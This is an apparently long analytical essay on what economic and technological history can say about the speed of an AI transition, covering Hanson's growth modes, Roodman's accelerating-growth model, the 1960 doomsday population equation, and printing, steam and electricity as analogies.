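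Koselleck suggests a more useful way to learn from events that never repeat. He held that although every event is unique, all history contains long-term conditions that can produce similar situations again. *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, which introduces a collection of his essays, describes a set of abstract categories that could show what future conflicts are likely to be about. Koselleck's examples include master and servant, friend and foe, and war and peace. Langewiesche (2021), in *Historische Anthropologie und Sprache bei Reinhart Koselleck*, points out that Koselleck's 1967 essay on history as life's teacher was not his last word, and asks whether his later work on forecasting revived the idea that history can teach.

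This resembles Lucas's search for the stable factors beneath a pattern. For AI, it is hard to know which conditions would last. Rivalry between states would probably continue as long as people govern them. It is much less clear whether categories drawn from human conflicts would apply to machines that did not share human needs.

### Critics and a later revision

Responses to Simon's theory have been partly favorable. In *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, Riebeling (2021) calls Simon's book groundbreaking but says it raises questions about politics, continuity and rupture that theorists of history must face. Theodoros Pelekanidis develops the political objection in *Critique of nation-state history is still relevant* (University of Oulu, 2022). He accepts that technology and ecology now shape how people imagine the future, but he doubts that a whole society can share one sense of history, because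 people experience climate change differently and have unequal access to technology.

Pelekanidis also thinks Simon underestimates the nation-state, whose schools still teach its own version of history. Simon believes historians lost public influence because they kept telling stories of gradual development to people worried about sudden change. Pelekanidis blames their long attachment to the nation-state, which he thinks made the discipline conservative. If he is right, historians could adopt a new theory of change and still have little public influence.

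Simon had anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote in 2018 that the technological vision of the future was not the only one. In his book, he accepts that a general theory will miss particular differences and says that movements for equal rights still need stories of gradual development. He went further in a later interview with Medzibrodszky, in *Taming the Anthropocene*, saying that several kinds of historical understanding exist side by side and that "the new is not going to replace the old." This largely answers the complaint that he describes a single outlook for everyone, but it does not settle the dispute about the nation-state.

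His later position also leaves more room for precedents. If different kinds of change can happen at once, part of an AI transition could be fairly ordinary while another part was new. Historians might learn something about how offices will adopt AI from how offices adopted earlier machines, even if they could learn nothing from that comparison about how a superintelligence would behave.

### Living memory and the written record

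Koselleck's space of experience includes what people remember and what others have passed on to them. One can contain far more upheaval than the other. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, illustrates the difference with two invented Americans who each live 80 years.

Thomas Avery, born in rural Georgia in 1865, grows up on a farm where mules pull the plow and his mother cooks over an open fire. He leaves school after two years to work in the cotton fields. He later moves to Chicago, where he works in a meatpacking plant, a steel mill and finally an insurance office. By his death in 1945, he has seen electric light, cars, airplanes, two world wars and the atomic bomb. R Street remarks that a fifteenth-century peasant would have recognized most of the life Avery was born into, while we would find the life he left broadly familiar.

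Mary Gonzalez, born in New Jersey in 1945, becomes a legal secretary, earns a degree at night school and eventually runs a law firm's human resources department. She sees the civil rights movement, the rise of the internet and the beginnings of modern AI before she dies in 2025. But she lives her whole life in a world of cars, commercial flights, high schools, large corporations and mass media, under the same political institutions.

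Someone who judged from a life like Mary's would underestimate how much can change in 80 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen makes the same point about people alive today. This supports the narrowest form of the argument about AI, that personal experience is a poor guide. It does not show that the written record is also a poor guide, because the record includes lives like Thomas's.

The comparison is limited because R Street made up both people and chose dates that sharpen the contrast. Both are also American. A woman born in a Chinese village in 1945 could have lived through a revolution, a famine and one of the fastest industrializations in history. How much upheaval people now alive remember depends a great deal on where they have lived.

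The historical record also doesn't suggest that upheaval is normal. R Street notes that a German farmer born in 1500 could have lived through the Reformation without changing his daily routine. An English laborer who died in 1820 might have heard of steam engines while still digging ditches by hand. R Street picks out only two periods as the clearest cases of deep change within a single lifetime: the one Thomas lived through and the one after the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of England's population. Reading history therefore widens the range of outcomes a person should consider, but it doesn't make the most dramatic ones likely.

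R Street also draws a practical lesson from the Black Death, warning against using law to hold in place an economy that is already changing rapidly. So many workers died that the survivors could demand better pay. England's rulers responded with the Statute of Laborers of 1351, which tried to hold wages down and threatened to imprison people who changed jobs. They could not enforce it, and wages eventually rose anyway.

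This comparison follows the old idea that history teaches lessons for life, and it is reasonable as long as people still run governments and work for wages. R Street does not extend the comparison to a singularity, in which machines advance so quickly that existing institutions become obsolete, because it thinks policymakers could do little to prepare for that.

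## What the long record of economic growth implies

Economic historians have estimated the world's total output back to the Stone Age. Some researchers find a few sharp accelerations in this record and use them to estimate the odds and speed of another. Others fit a single accelerating curve to the same figures, and still others doubt that the early figures can support either description.

### Growth modes

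A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides human history into hunting, farming and industry, and adds an earlier mode for the growth of animal brains. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the output figures for earlier periods are mostly population estimates.

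| Mode | What doubled | When it became dominant | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | Size of the largest animal brains | About 550 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Hunting | World output | About 2 million years ago | 230,000 years |
| Farming | World output | About 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industry | World output | After 1730 | 58 years at first, later 15 |

The hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast as brain size had, farming about 270 times as fast as hunting, and industry nearly 60 times as fast as farming. Ten years later, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson rounded the last two speedups to 250 and 60 and concluded that another of that size would make the world economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month."

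That range is somewhat faster than his own figures support. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. His answer is closer to the preferred model in his earlier paper, in which industrial growth was still speeding up toward a doubling time of about six years, and the next mode would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Either way, an economy growing that fast would change more in a year than the industrial economy has in a century.

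Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that we would be fools to confidently expect the pattern to continue, but that it seemed "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see." He also looked for a possible cause. An improvement to one industry cannot multiply the growth of the whole economy, because each industry is only a small part of it. Even radical advances in manufacturing equipment would affect less than a tenth of American output. Human labor is a much larger part, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work would remove this limit, because companies can build a machine much faster than parents and schools can raise and educate a worker.

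The forecast therefore combines an outside view with an inside view. It takes the size of the speedup from past transitions and uses reasoning about labor to connect that speedup with AI.

### How much a few transitions can show

Hanson's forecast depends heavily on how he divided up the past. In one version of his model, he added together modes of steady growth. The transition to industry was too gradual for three modes to fit, so he needed a fourth, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903. Counting that mode makes the past speedups much less alike. If the next speedup matched one of the four in that version, the new doubling time could be about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

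Hanson preferred a version that treats the whole period since farming as one slow transition to industry. The past speedups then look similar, and his estimates for the next mode differ by only a week. This precision, which he called "remarkably precise," comes from merging two smaller speedups into a large one. Merging them has some justification, since nobody clearly understands what the 58-year mode was. But a forecaster who is unsure whether to merge them should also be unsure whether the next doubling time would be two weeks or four years.

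He tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The simple version implied 35-fold growth in output, very close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version implied only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the transition to industry too late. Industrial growth had begun well before 1900, so the test is useful evidence about growth within a mode. Testing whether the method can predict a new mode would require using only data from before that mode was visible, which for industry means before about 1700.

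The timing of the next transition is even harder to estimate. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, the preferred version puts the transition in 1976 or 1996 based on hunting and farming, and in 2072 based on brains. The first two dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper.

The transitions can also supply a base rate for breaks, but it depends on whether we count doublings of output or years. According to IEEE Spectrum, output doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. Two breaks in 26 doublings suggest a chance of about 1 in 13 per doubling. At 15 years per doubling, a century contains nearly seven doublings, so the chance of a break in the next hundred years would be roughly 40 percent. If we count years instead, two breaks in two million years suggest a chance of only about 1 in 10,000 per century.

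One reason to prefer the first count comes from an explanation Hanson considers, in which a larger economy gives people more chances to discover a new way of growing. Breaks should then come more often in calendar time as the economy expands. This is plausible, but two transitions can hardly confirm it. Estimating the odds of another break from history therefore requires some prior idea of what causes breaks.

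### One accelerating curve

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes a similar record without dividing it into separate modes. Roodman studied the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. His figures for annual world output begin at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people each producing $400, in 1990 dollars) and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

On average, the larger the economy became, the faster it grew in percentage terms. This is superexponential growth, and Roodman describes it with the equation

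growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *y* is output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, and the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last.

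Doubling times that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, as they did in Yudkowsky's calculation about computer chips. If the economy starts at 3 percent growth, the first doubling takes about 19 years, and the following ones take 13, 9, 6 and so on. The total never exceeds about 61 years, by which time output would be infinite. Output would become infinite within a finite time for any value of *B* above zero.

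The equation is closely related to ordinary economics, even though an infinite economy is impossible. Roodman illustrates the connection with an economy that has one unit each of labor, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation they add four units to each input instead of one, which raises each from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by 3 × 3, to 36, so output grows ninefold in the second generation after growing fourfold in the first.

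The acceleration depends on technology, because one person can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else. The economist Robert Solow avoided this acceleration in his influential growth model by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how much a society invests in research. That assumption fits the fairly steady growth of rich countries over the past century, but it fits less well with the long record or with the fact that richer societies spend more on research.

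Roodman added random shocks to the equation because plagues, wars and lucky inventions have all affected growth. He then ran thousands of simulated histories. Because of these shocks, one of twenty histories that began in 10,000 BC took off by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000. The median date of infinite output was 1527. When he started from the actual economy of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years on either side. That range assumes that the equation has the right form.

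He then tested the equation by fitting it to the record up to a given date, simulating the next period, and checking where actual output fell among the results. With data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he had added the earlier surprises to the data. Since 1990, output has fallen in the low part of the simulated range four times in a row. If the model were correct, actual output would have been spread more evenly across the simulated range.

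By Roodman's own test, economic growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, even though the Industrial Revolution looks like a ripple on his curve when the graph is suitably scaled. This is good evidence for the answer that appeals to past breaks, because his model was built to describe growth without them.

### How much time the curve leaves

In the simple version of the equation, without random shocks, the growth rate alone determines how much time is left before output becomes infinite. The quantity 1 ÷ *y*ᴮ falls by the same amount, *B* × *s*, each year. It reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Dividing what remains by the yearly fall gives

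years left = 1 ÷ (*B* × growth rate)

With *B* at 0.55 and growth at 3 percent a year, the time until output becomes infinite is 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Counting from 2019, that would be around 2080. The median date of 2047 is only 28 years from 2019, and under the same formula an economy 28 years from infinite output should be growing by about 6.5 percent a year.

The world economy has grown much more slowly than that. According to Roodman, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of about 3.7 percent a year. His model reaches 2047 because it calculates growth from the size of the economy and its whole history since 10,000 BC, without using the current growth rate. Hanson's preferred model had a similar problem. It predicted that the industrial mode would overtake the older one in 2020, when growth would be about 5.5 percent.

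Someone who trusts the long record can treat the slow decades as bad luck and expect growth to catch up. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Someone who gives more weight to recent decades can say that the process has changed, perhaps because new ideas are getting harder to find. The formula doesn't show which view is right, but growth over the coming decades will provide evidence, because it has to rise well above its recent rate before the middle of the century if the curve still holds.

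Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or any other year. An infinite result usually means that a model has left out something that becomes important at extreme values. For instance, his equation assumes that innovations spread around the world instantly, but real ones take time. Adding delays to the equation removes the infinity, but output can still become extremely large.

Adding natural resources can reverse the result. In one simulation, the growing economy used up its resources faster than sunlight could renew them, and a sudden boom turned into a collapse. Roodman therefore takes the infinity as a sign of instability. When growth feeds on itself, small differences in conditions can lead to very different outcomes, including a crash. He thinks AI is the most plausible route to another economic explosion, but he draws no timetable from this and considers a wide range of futures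 credible.

This reading is more cautious than the date of 2047 suggests, but also less informative, because a model that allows for stagnation, explosion and collapse is hard to prove wrong. It is mainly an argument against being confident that growth will stay near 3 percent because it has done so within living memory.

### Doomsday on November 13, 2026

A famous forecast based on this kind of curve has now reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They found that the estimates closely fit the formula

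population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)⁰·⁹⁹

where "years left" means the time until late 2026, when the population would become infinite. The formula missed the historical estimates by only about 7 percent on average. It also implies that the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the years left, which is Roodman's relationship with *B* close to 1.

They had a reason to expect growth to accelerate. Animals in a crowded space usually compete. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for instance, multiply more slowly as the bottle fills. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at keeping its members alive. The pattern also had a long record. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

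The choice of November 13 as the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday, and in 2026 it also fell on a Friday. The calculation gave 2026.87, which is in the middle of November, but with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the forecast actually ranged from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

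Von Foerster and colleagues probably did not expect the population to approach infinity at all. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death," and that preventing this would require a "peoplo-stat," a control mechanism that kept the population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some limit to take effect. The forecast was also conditional, since the paper's subtitle said that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown."

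The doomsday formula did well for about three decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway from the formula's publication to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

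The process behind the population figures had changed much earlier. Roodman notes that the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula implied a rate of only about 1.7 percent in 1968, which helps explain how the population came to exceed the forecast. But it also implied that growth would keep rising, to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1994, while actual growth was falling. Someone who compared growth rates could have seen the problem by 1980, but the forecast would have looked successful for another ten years or more to someone who compared only the totals, because the population was above the forecast and took time to fall below it.

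After that, the formula failed. At the start of 2026 it implied a population of about 200 billion, but the actual figure was a little over 8 billion. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen attributes the formula's failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave out that choice, but the paper recommended it.

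The failure fits the Lucas critique, since the regularity broke down once people stopped turning greater wealth into more children. It also affects how much we should trust later curves of the same type. Roodman uses output instead of population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. That is sensible, and output did not slow as much as population did. But the switch also replaces a measure on which the accelerating curve failed with one on which it has not clearly failed. The date at which such curves reach infinity is also unstable. When Hanson fitted the simplest one to world output, it reached infinity in 2004.

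### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy for most of economic history. The economist Michael Kremer claimed in 1993 that this pattern held from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and researchers concerned with AI often cite his claim as a reason to expect further acceleration.

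Much of the evidence is very weak. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, the exponent could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean that growth did not accelerate before industry.

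An error in a single ancient figure can change the result. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave an example in comments on the work. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower before AD 1, and the record seems to show acceleration. But if the population actually only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more plausible, and the apparent acceleration largely disappears.

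Garfinkel prefers another description, in which growth changed once, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks it fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. It also agrees better with economic historians, who describe different causes of growth in different periods. Hunter populations may have grown mainly because humans were still evolving. Farming populations grew because people cleared land and spread better crops and animals. Industrial growth came from fossil fuels, mass education and organized research. He is suspicious of a single equation that describes all three periods.

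Christiano accepted the criticism of the ancient data but drew a different conclusion. He argued that the best figures, those since 1500, show growth speeding up over several centuries instead of switching cleanly from one steady rate to another. A model with separate growth modes also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And if many causes changed during the Industrial Revolution, someone who believes in a sharp break has to explain why they changed together. Garfinkel answered that one change could have triggered others, and that growth during such a transition need not follow any simple curve.

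Roodman replied to Garfinkel as well, mainly arguing that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, while the important question is whether it is greater than zero. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is well below 1 and still leads to infinite output. He also objected that neither Garfinkel nor most other writers had stated how large and how regular the random errors in their models should be. Without that, almost any curve can "fit," because any gap between the curve and the data can be treated as random error.

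Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. His range for the exponent also includes values nearly as high as Roodman's, so it can't rule out acceleration. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his own tests had suggested. In *A note on historical economic growth*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky takes a similar middle position, calling the past data "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

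The two sides disagree more about the past than about the future. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the chance that it will jump at least once more is over 50 percent. His estimate has no deadline, so centuries of steady growth could come first. Roodman noted that treating past growth as a series of episodes does not make extreme outcomes less likely, since Hanson had used that approach to forecast an economy that doubles within weeks.

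Their disagreement affects what a forecaster should look for. On Roodman's curve, acceleration is normal and needs no special cause, so the slow growth of recent decades requires an explanation. If the Industrial Revolution was a single transition with its own causes, growth may stay near its present rate until something comparable happens. Forecasters could then learn little about AI from the long record without a separate argument that AI is comparable.

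### Which past cases to use

Forecasts of an AI transition depend on what it is compared with. Hanson groups it with the arrival of brains, humans, farming and industry, which implies that the economy will soon double within weeks. Kurzweil's reference class was Moore's law, which suggests that a steady trend will continue. An online commenter instead chose "beliefs in coming of a new world," which would make the idea a familiar mistake.

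In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute over which past cases to compare "reference class tennis." To show how easy it is to propose a class, he adds his own, whose other members are the origin of life and the point when human designers began doing what only natural evolution had done before. From these cases he could conclude that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative." He does not think this proves anything, and would rather reason from causes.

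Yudkowsky objects mainly to using a reference class to end an argument. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they had usually finished in the past. A researcher who knows this can ignore a student's reasons for expecting to do better this time, because the student has already written many similar essays. Yudkowsky compares this case to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

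Hanson's post about growth modes had relied on the same general finding. He warned readers to expect "excuses" for why the next transition would be an exception, and said that people like to show off their inside knowledge. Yudkowsky objected that experiments on homework cannot show that four transitions over hundreds of millions of years are all the evidence we need about AI. He suggested looking at the bare facts. Animal brains once doubled in size every 34 million years, and farming populations doubled every 860 years. It is not obvious how much this reveals about a machine that improves itself.

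Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of stopping the discussion, since he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He said that calling a type of argument usually weak is different from refusing to hear it. He also described the two views as ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on simple, visible features that have proved useful elsewhere and inside views relying on hidden features and longer chains of inference. He proposed that they compare the track records of the concepts each of them used, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving."

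Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end discussions, but maintained that he had done so in the post. He added that people often search for a reference class that supports what they already believe, and then present the result as neutral. Under Hanson's proposal, somebody still has to decide which features make two cases similar, so this danger remains, but the decision is easier to criticize.

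The class of "beliefs in coming of a new world" is weak because its success rate of zero depends on leaving out people who were right, such as the Europeans of the late eighteenth century who expected life on earth to become very different. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, but nobody could have compiled the list if one predicting the end of humanity had come true. Moore's law is a better class for forecasting chips, although nearly all of its cases come from a period when humans did the research. Hanson's class is the most relevant to growth in the whole economy, but it has very few members, and they differ greatly.

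A forecaster can give weight to more than one reference class. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Hanson's class is the right one and that breaks come once every 13 doublings, and otherwise expects no break. The chance of a new growth mode within a century would then be about 4 percent, a tenth of the rough 40 percent figure. That is low enough for the forecaster to expect ordinary growth, but about 400 times the estimate from counting breaks per year.

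## What printing, steam, electricity and nuclear weapons can teach

A forecaster who gives weight to several reference classes still has to decide which past cases belong in them. There have been few growth modes, and the early ones left little evidence. Printing, steam power, electricity and nuclear weapons are much better documented, and writers on AI often compare it with one of them. The four technologies differed greatly in how quickly they arrived, how soon their effects followed, and how well people at the time foresaw those effects.

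### What makes an analogy evidence

A past case supports a forecast when the cause of its outcome is also present in the new case. American factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, partly because their owners had no reason to scrap steam-driven plants that still worked. If companies that adopt AI also have to abandon expensive equipment that still works, they have the same reason to wait. Calling both AI and electricity revolutionary describes a shared impression rather than a shared cause, and it supports forecasts of fast and slow change equally well.

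The philosopher Mary Hesse stated more exactly in the 1960s when a known case can guide expectations about another. She argued that the two cases must share the features that caused the outcome in the known case, and that no known difference between them may remove that cause.

The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt developed a routine for comparing past and present situations in *Thinking in Time*, a 1986 book for government officials. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's version. An official writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper and lists points below it in two columns, "similar" and "different." An official who cannot find at least three points for each column should consult a historian. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) adds that Neustadt and May also wanted officials to separate what was known, unclear and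 presumed, and to ask what new evidence would change their minds.

Donato's main example of good practice is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. They also considered the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade but found them less instructive. Donato's example of bad practice is the frequent comparison of Saddam Hussein with Hitler before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These cases illustrate careful and careless comparison, but they are weak evidence that careful comparison improves forecasts, because everyone who cites them already knows how they ended.

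Hindsight also affects the choice of technologies. Printing, steam, electricity and nuclear weapons are famous because their effects were large. Airships and supersonic airliners also impressed people in their time, but they rarely appear in comparisons with AI. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reduced this problem in their own field by collecting 350 financial crises from eight centuries. From these they argued in late 2008 and early 2009 that the crisis then under way could hold back American growth for at least another five to seven years. A forecaster cannot learn from four famous successes how often a new technology transforms society, but can learn what made their effects come quickly or slowly and check whether AI has the same features.

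The *Applied History Manifesto* proposes a council of historians to advise the US president, and suggests that its charter begin with Thucydides' view that the future will resemble the past "so long as men are men." That view rests on human nature, a shared cause that makes it reasonable to compare one war or financial panic with another. Human nature is a less secure basis for comparison if machines come to do much of the work and make some of the decisions.

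### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in the German city of Mainz around 1450. In 1492 the abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote an argument, which he had printed two years later, urging monks to keep copying books by hand. He said that writing on parchment could last a thousand years and doubted that a paper book would survive more than two hundred. He was comparing the methods by durability, which mattered to a monastery library, but the main advantage of printing was that it made books cheap.

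Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, while presses spread to 205 cities, about 11 percent of the cities in the countries he studied. This was fast for the fifteenth century, but it may not have been a discontinuity. Grace notes that book prices seem to have fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The number of books produced jumped after Gutenberg, but not by much more than in neighboring centuries. The clearer effect was that book production began to grow faster. Between 1500 and 1800, printing technology changed little and book prices fell only modestly.

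Economists have found no sign of the printing press in national productivity or income figures, so Dittmar compared cities instead. Cities that had a press by 1500 grew at a 60 percent higher rate over the next century than similar cities without one. One of his estimates, which allows for universities, ports and other advantages, implies that a city with a press ended the century about 21 percent larger than a similar city that had started at the same size.

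Dittmar tested whether printers had moved to cities that were about to prosper. He found that cities that adopted printing had grown no faster than others in the century before 1500. He also used distance from Mainz as a test. At first only a few people knew how to make type, and they carried the technique outward from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier. Distance from Mainz had no connection with growth before printing arrived. When he used distance to isolate the part of adoption that depended on location, he still found that printing had a large effect on growth.

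He attributes much of this effect to commercial skills. Between 1480 and 1550, printers published hundreds of manuals that taught merchants how to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. It helped to have a press in town because books were expensive to move. Shipping and insuring 21 of them from Lyon in France to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Ports, where merchants had the most use for these skills, gained the most. In other cities the advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

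Printing also helped break the religious unity of western Europe. Protestants used it to spread the Reformation, and wars between Protestants and Catholics followed. German cities with early presses grew more slowly than other German cities between 1500 and 1800, which Dittmar connects with the Thirty Years War. He argues that the religious wars were partly a result of printing, which had spread the ideas people fought over. In a later study, Dittmar and Seabold found that printing books on business education was associated with city growth, while printing Protestant works was associated with changes in city institutions.

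Historians disagree about how much of the change to credit to the press itself. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing transformed scholarship by widely spreading, standardizing and preserving texts. Astronomers in different cities could work from the same printed tables and correct errors in the next edition, whereas every round of hand copying introduced new errors.

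Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were not reliably alike. Printers made corrections partway through a print run, so copies of the same edition differed, and pirates reprinted books without permission. A pirated version of Martin Luther's German translation of scripture reached readers before the authorized one. In Johns's account, readers could trust printed books only after printers, booksellers and scholars had spent generations building rules and reputations.

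If Eisenstein is right, a careful observer in 1450 could have worked out many of printing's effects from what the press did. On Johns's account, the effects depended on institutions that did not yet exist, which is closer to Cowen's view that nobody at the start of printing had much idea of what would follow. Dittmar's evidence doesn't settle the question, because printing houses were also meeting places for scholars, merchants and craftsmen, so a city that adopted the press gained the technology and a meeting place at the same time.

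The history of printing suggests that the most important effects of AI might not appear in economic statistics. Someone who followed only national productivity after 1450 would have missed the growth of port cities and the Reformation. But AI can write new material and help design its successor, whereas the press copied what people had written and did little to speed up its own improvement. The earliest known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, and industrial techniques continued to spread mainly through skilled workers who moved from place to place.

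### Steam and the Industrial Revolution

In 1776, the first commercial steam engines built to James Watt's design began operating, and Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith expected economies to grow, but he thought that a country which had become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed would probably have low wages and low profits. The physician Erasmus Darwin was bolder about the engine itself. In a poem published in 1791, he predicted that steam would soon pull barges, drive cars and carry "flying-chariot[s]" through the air. He was right about boats and land vehicles, but airplanes needed a lighter engine. Predicting the uses of the steam engine was apparently easier than predicting that incomes would rise for more than two centuries.

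Britain's early industrial growth was slow by modern standards. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimate of British output growth between 1801 and 1831 from about 3 percent a year to about 2 percent. Much of this growth came from a rising population. Output per person grew by only about 0.5 percent a year, a rate at which it takes nearly 140 years to double. The older estimates had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very quickly but began as a small part of the economy.

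Steam contributed little even to this modest growth at first. Crafts later estimated that it added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect after 1850, when high-pressure engines came into wide use. That was roughly a century after Watt's invention. American factories were also slow to adopt steam, and in 1869 they still got about 48 percent of their power from water.

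These findings are consistent with the long record of growth, though they may seem to conflict with it. Roodman's test showed that growth in the Industrial Revolution departed from a pattern going back thousands of years. But the change was gradual for the people living through it, who would have needed several decades of national statistics to notice it.

Workers waited even longer for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen compared British output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices:

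| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen called the first of these periods "Engels' pause," after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Allen argued that the new technology increased the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income until investment caught up. The economic historian Gregory Clark used different data on wages and prices and found larger gains for workers before 1840, so the severity of the pause is uncertain.

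Smooth growth in national output can also hide changes that are abrupt for particular workers. Britain had roughly 200,000 handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century. Their earnings collapsed as power looms took over, and within a few decades most of the trade had disappeared.

An AI transition could follow the same pattern, with slow national economic growth, sudden losses in particular occupations, and wages that lag behind output for longer than a working life. The later recovery in wages is a weaker guide. Steam engines replaced muscle, but factory owners still needed people to tend machines, keep accounts and design better engines, and this demand helped wages rise after 1840. If AI systems could also do most of that work, a main cause of the recovery would be missing.

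### Electricity

At the Paris exhibition of 1900, the historian Henry Adams saw a display of huge dynamos, machines that turn motion into electric current. Adams, who collected signs that progress was accelerating, later wrote that he began to feel the dynamos "as a moral force," much as early Christians had felt the cross. In 1900, American factories had barely begun to use electric power. According to a History News Network summary of a paper by the economic historian Paul David, electric bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

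The following figures, calculated from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, show how American factories switched to electric motors.

| Year | Electric motors as a share of factory horsepower | Share of the motors' power that factories bought from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Productivity lagged behind these figures. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) reports total factor productivity growth, which is the growth in output that remains after allowing for growth in labor and capital. In American manufacturing, it was less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, so most of the improvement came after much of the switch to electric power.

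David and Wright attribute the delay to how factories used electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Owners arranged machines around the shafts, often on several floors. When they first bought electric motors, many kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the building and the order of work much as before.

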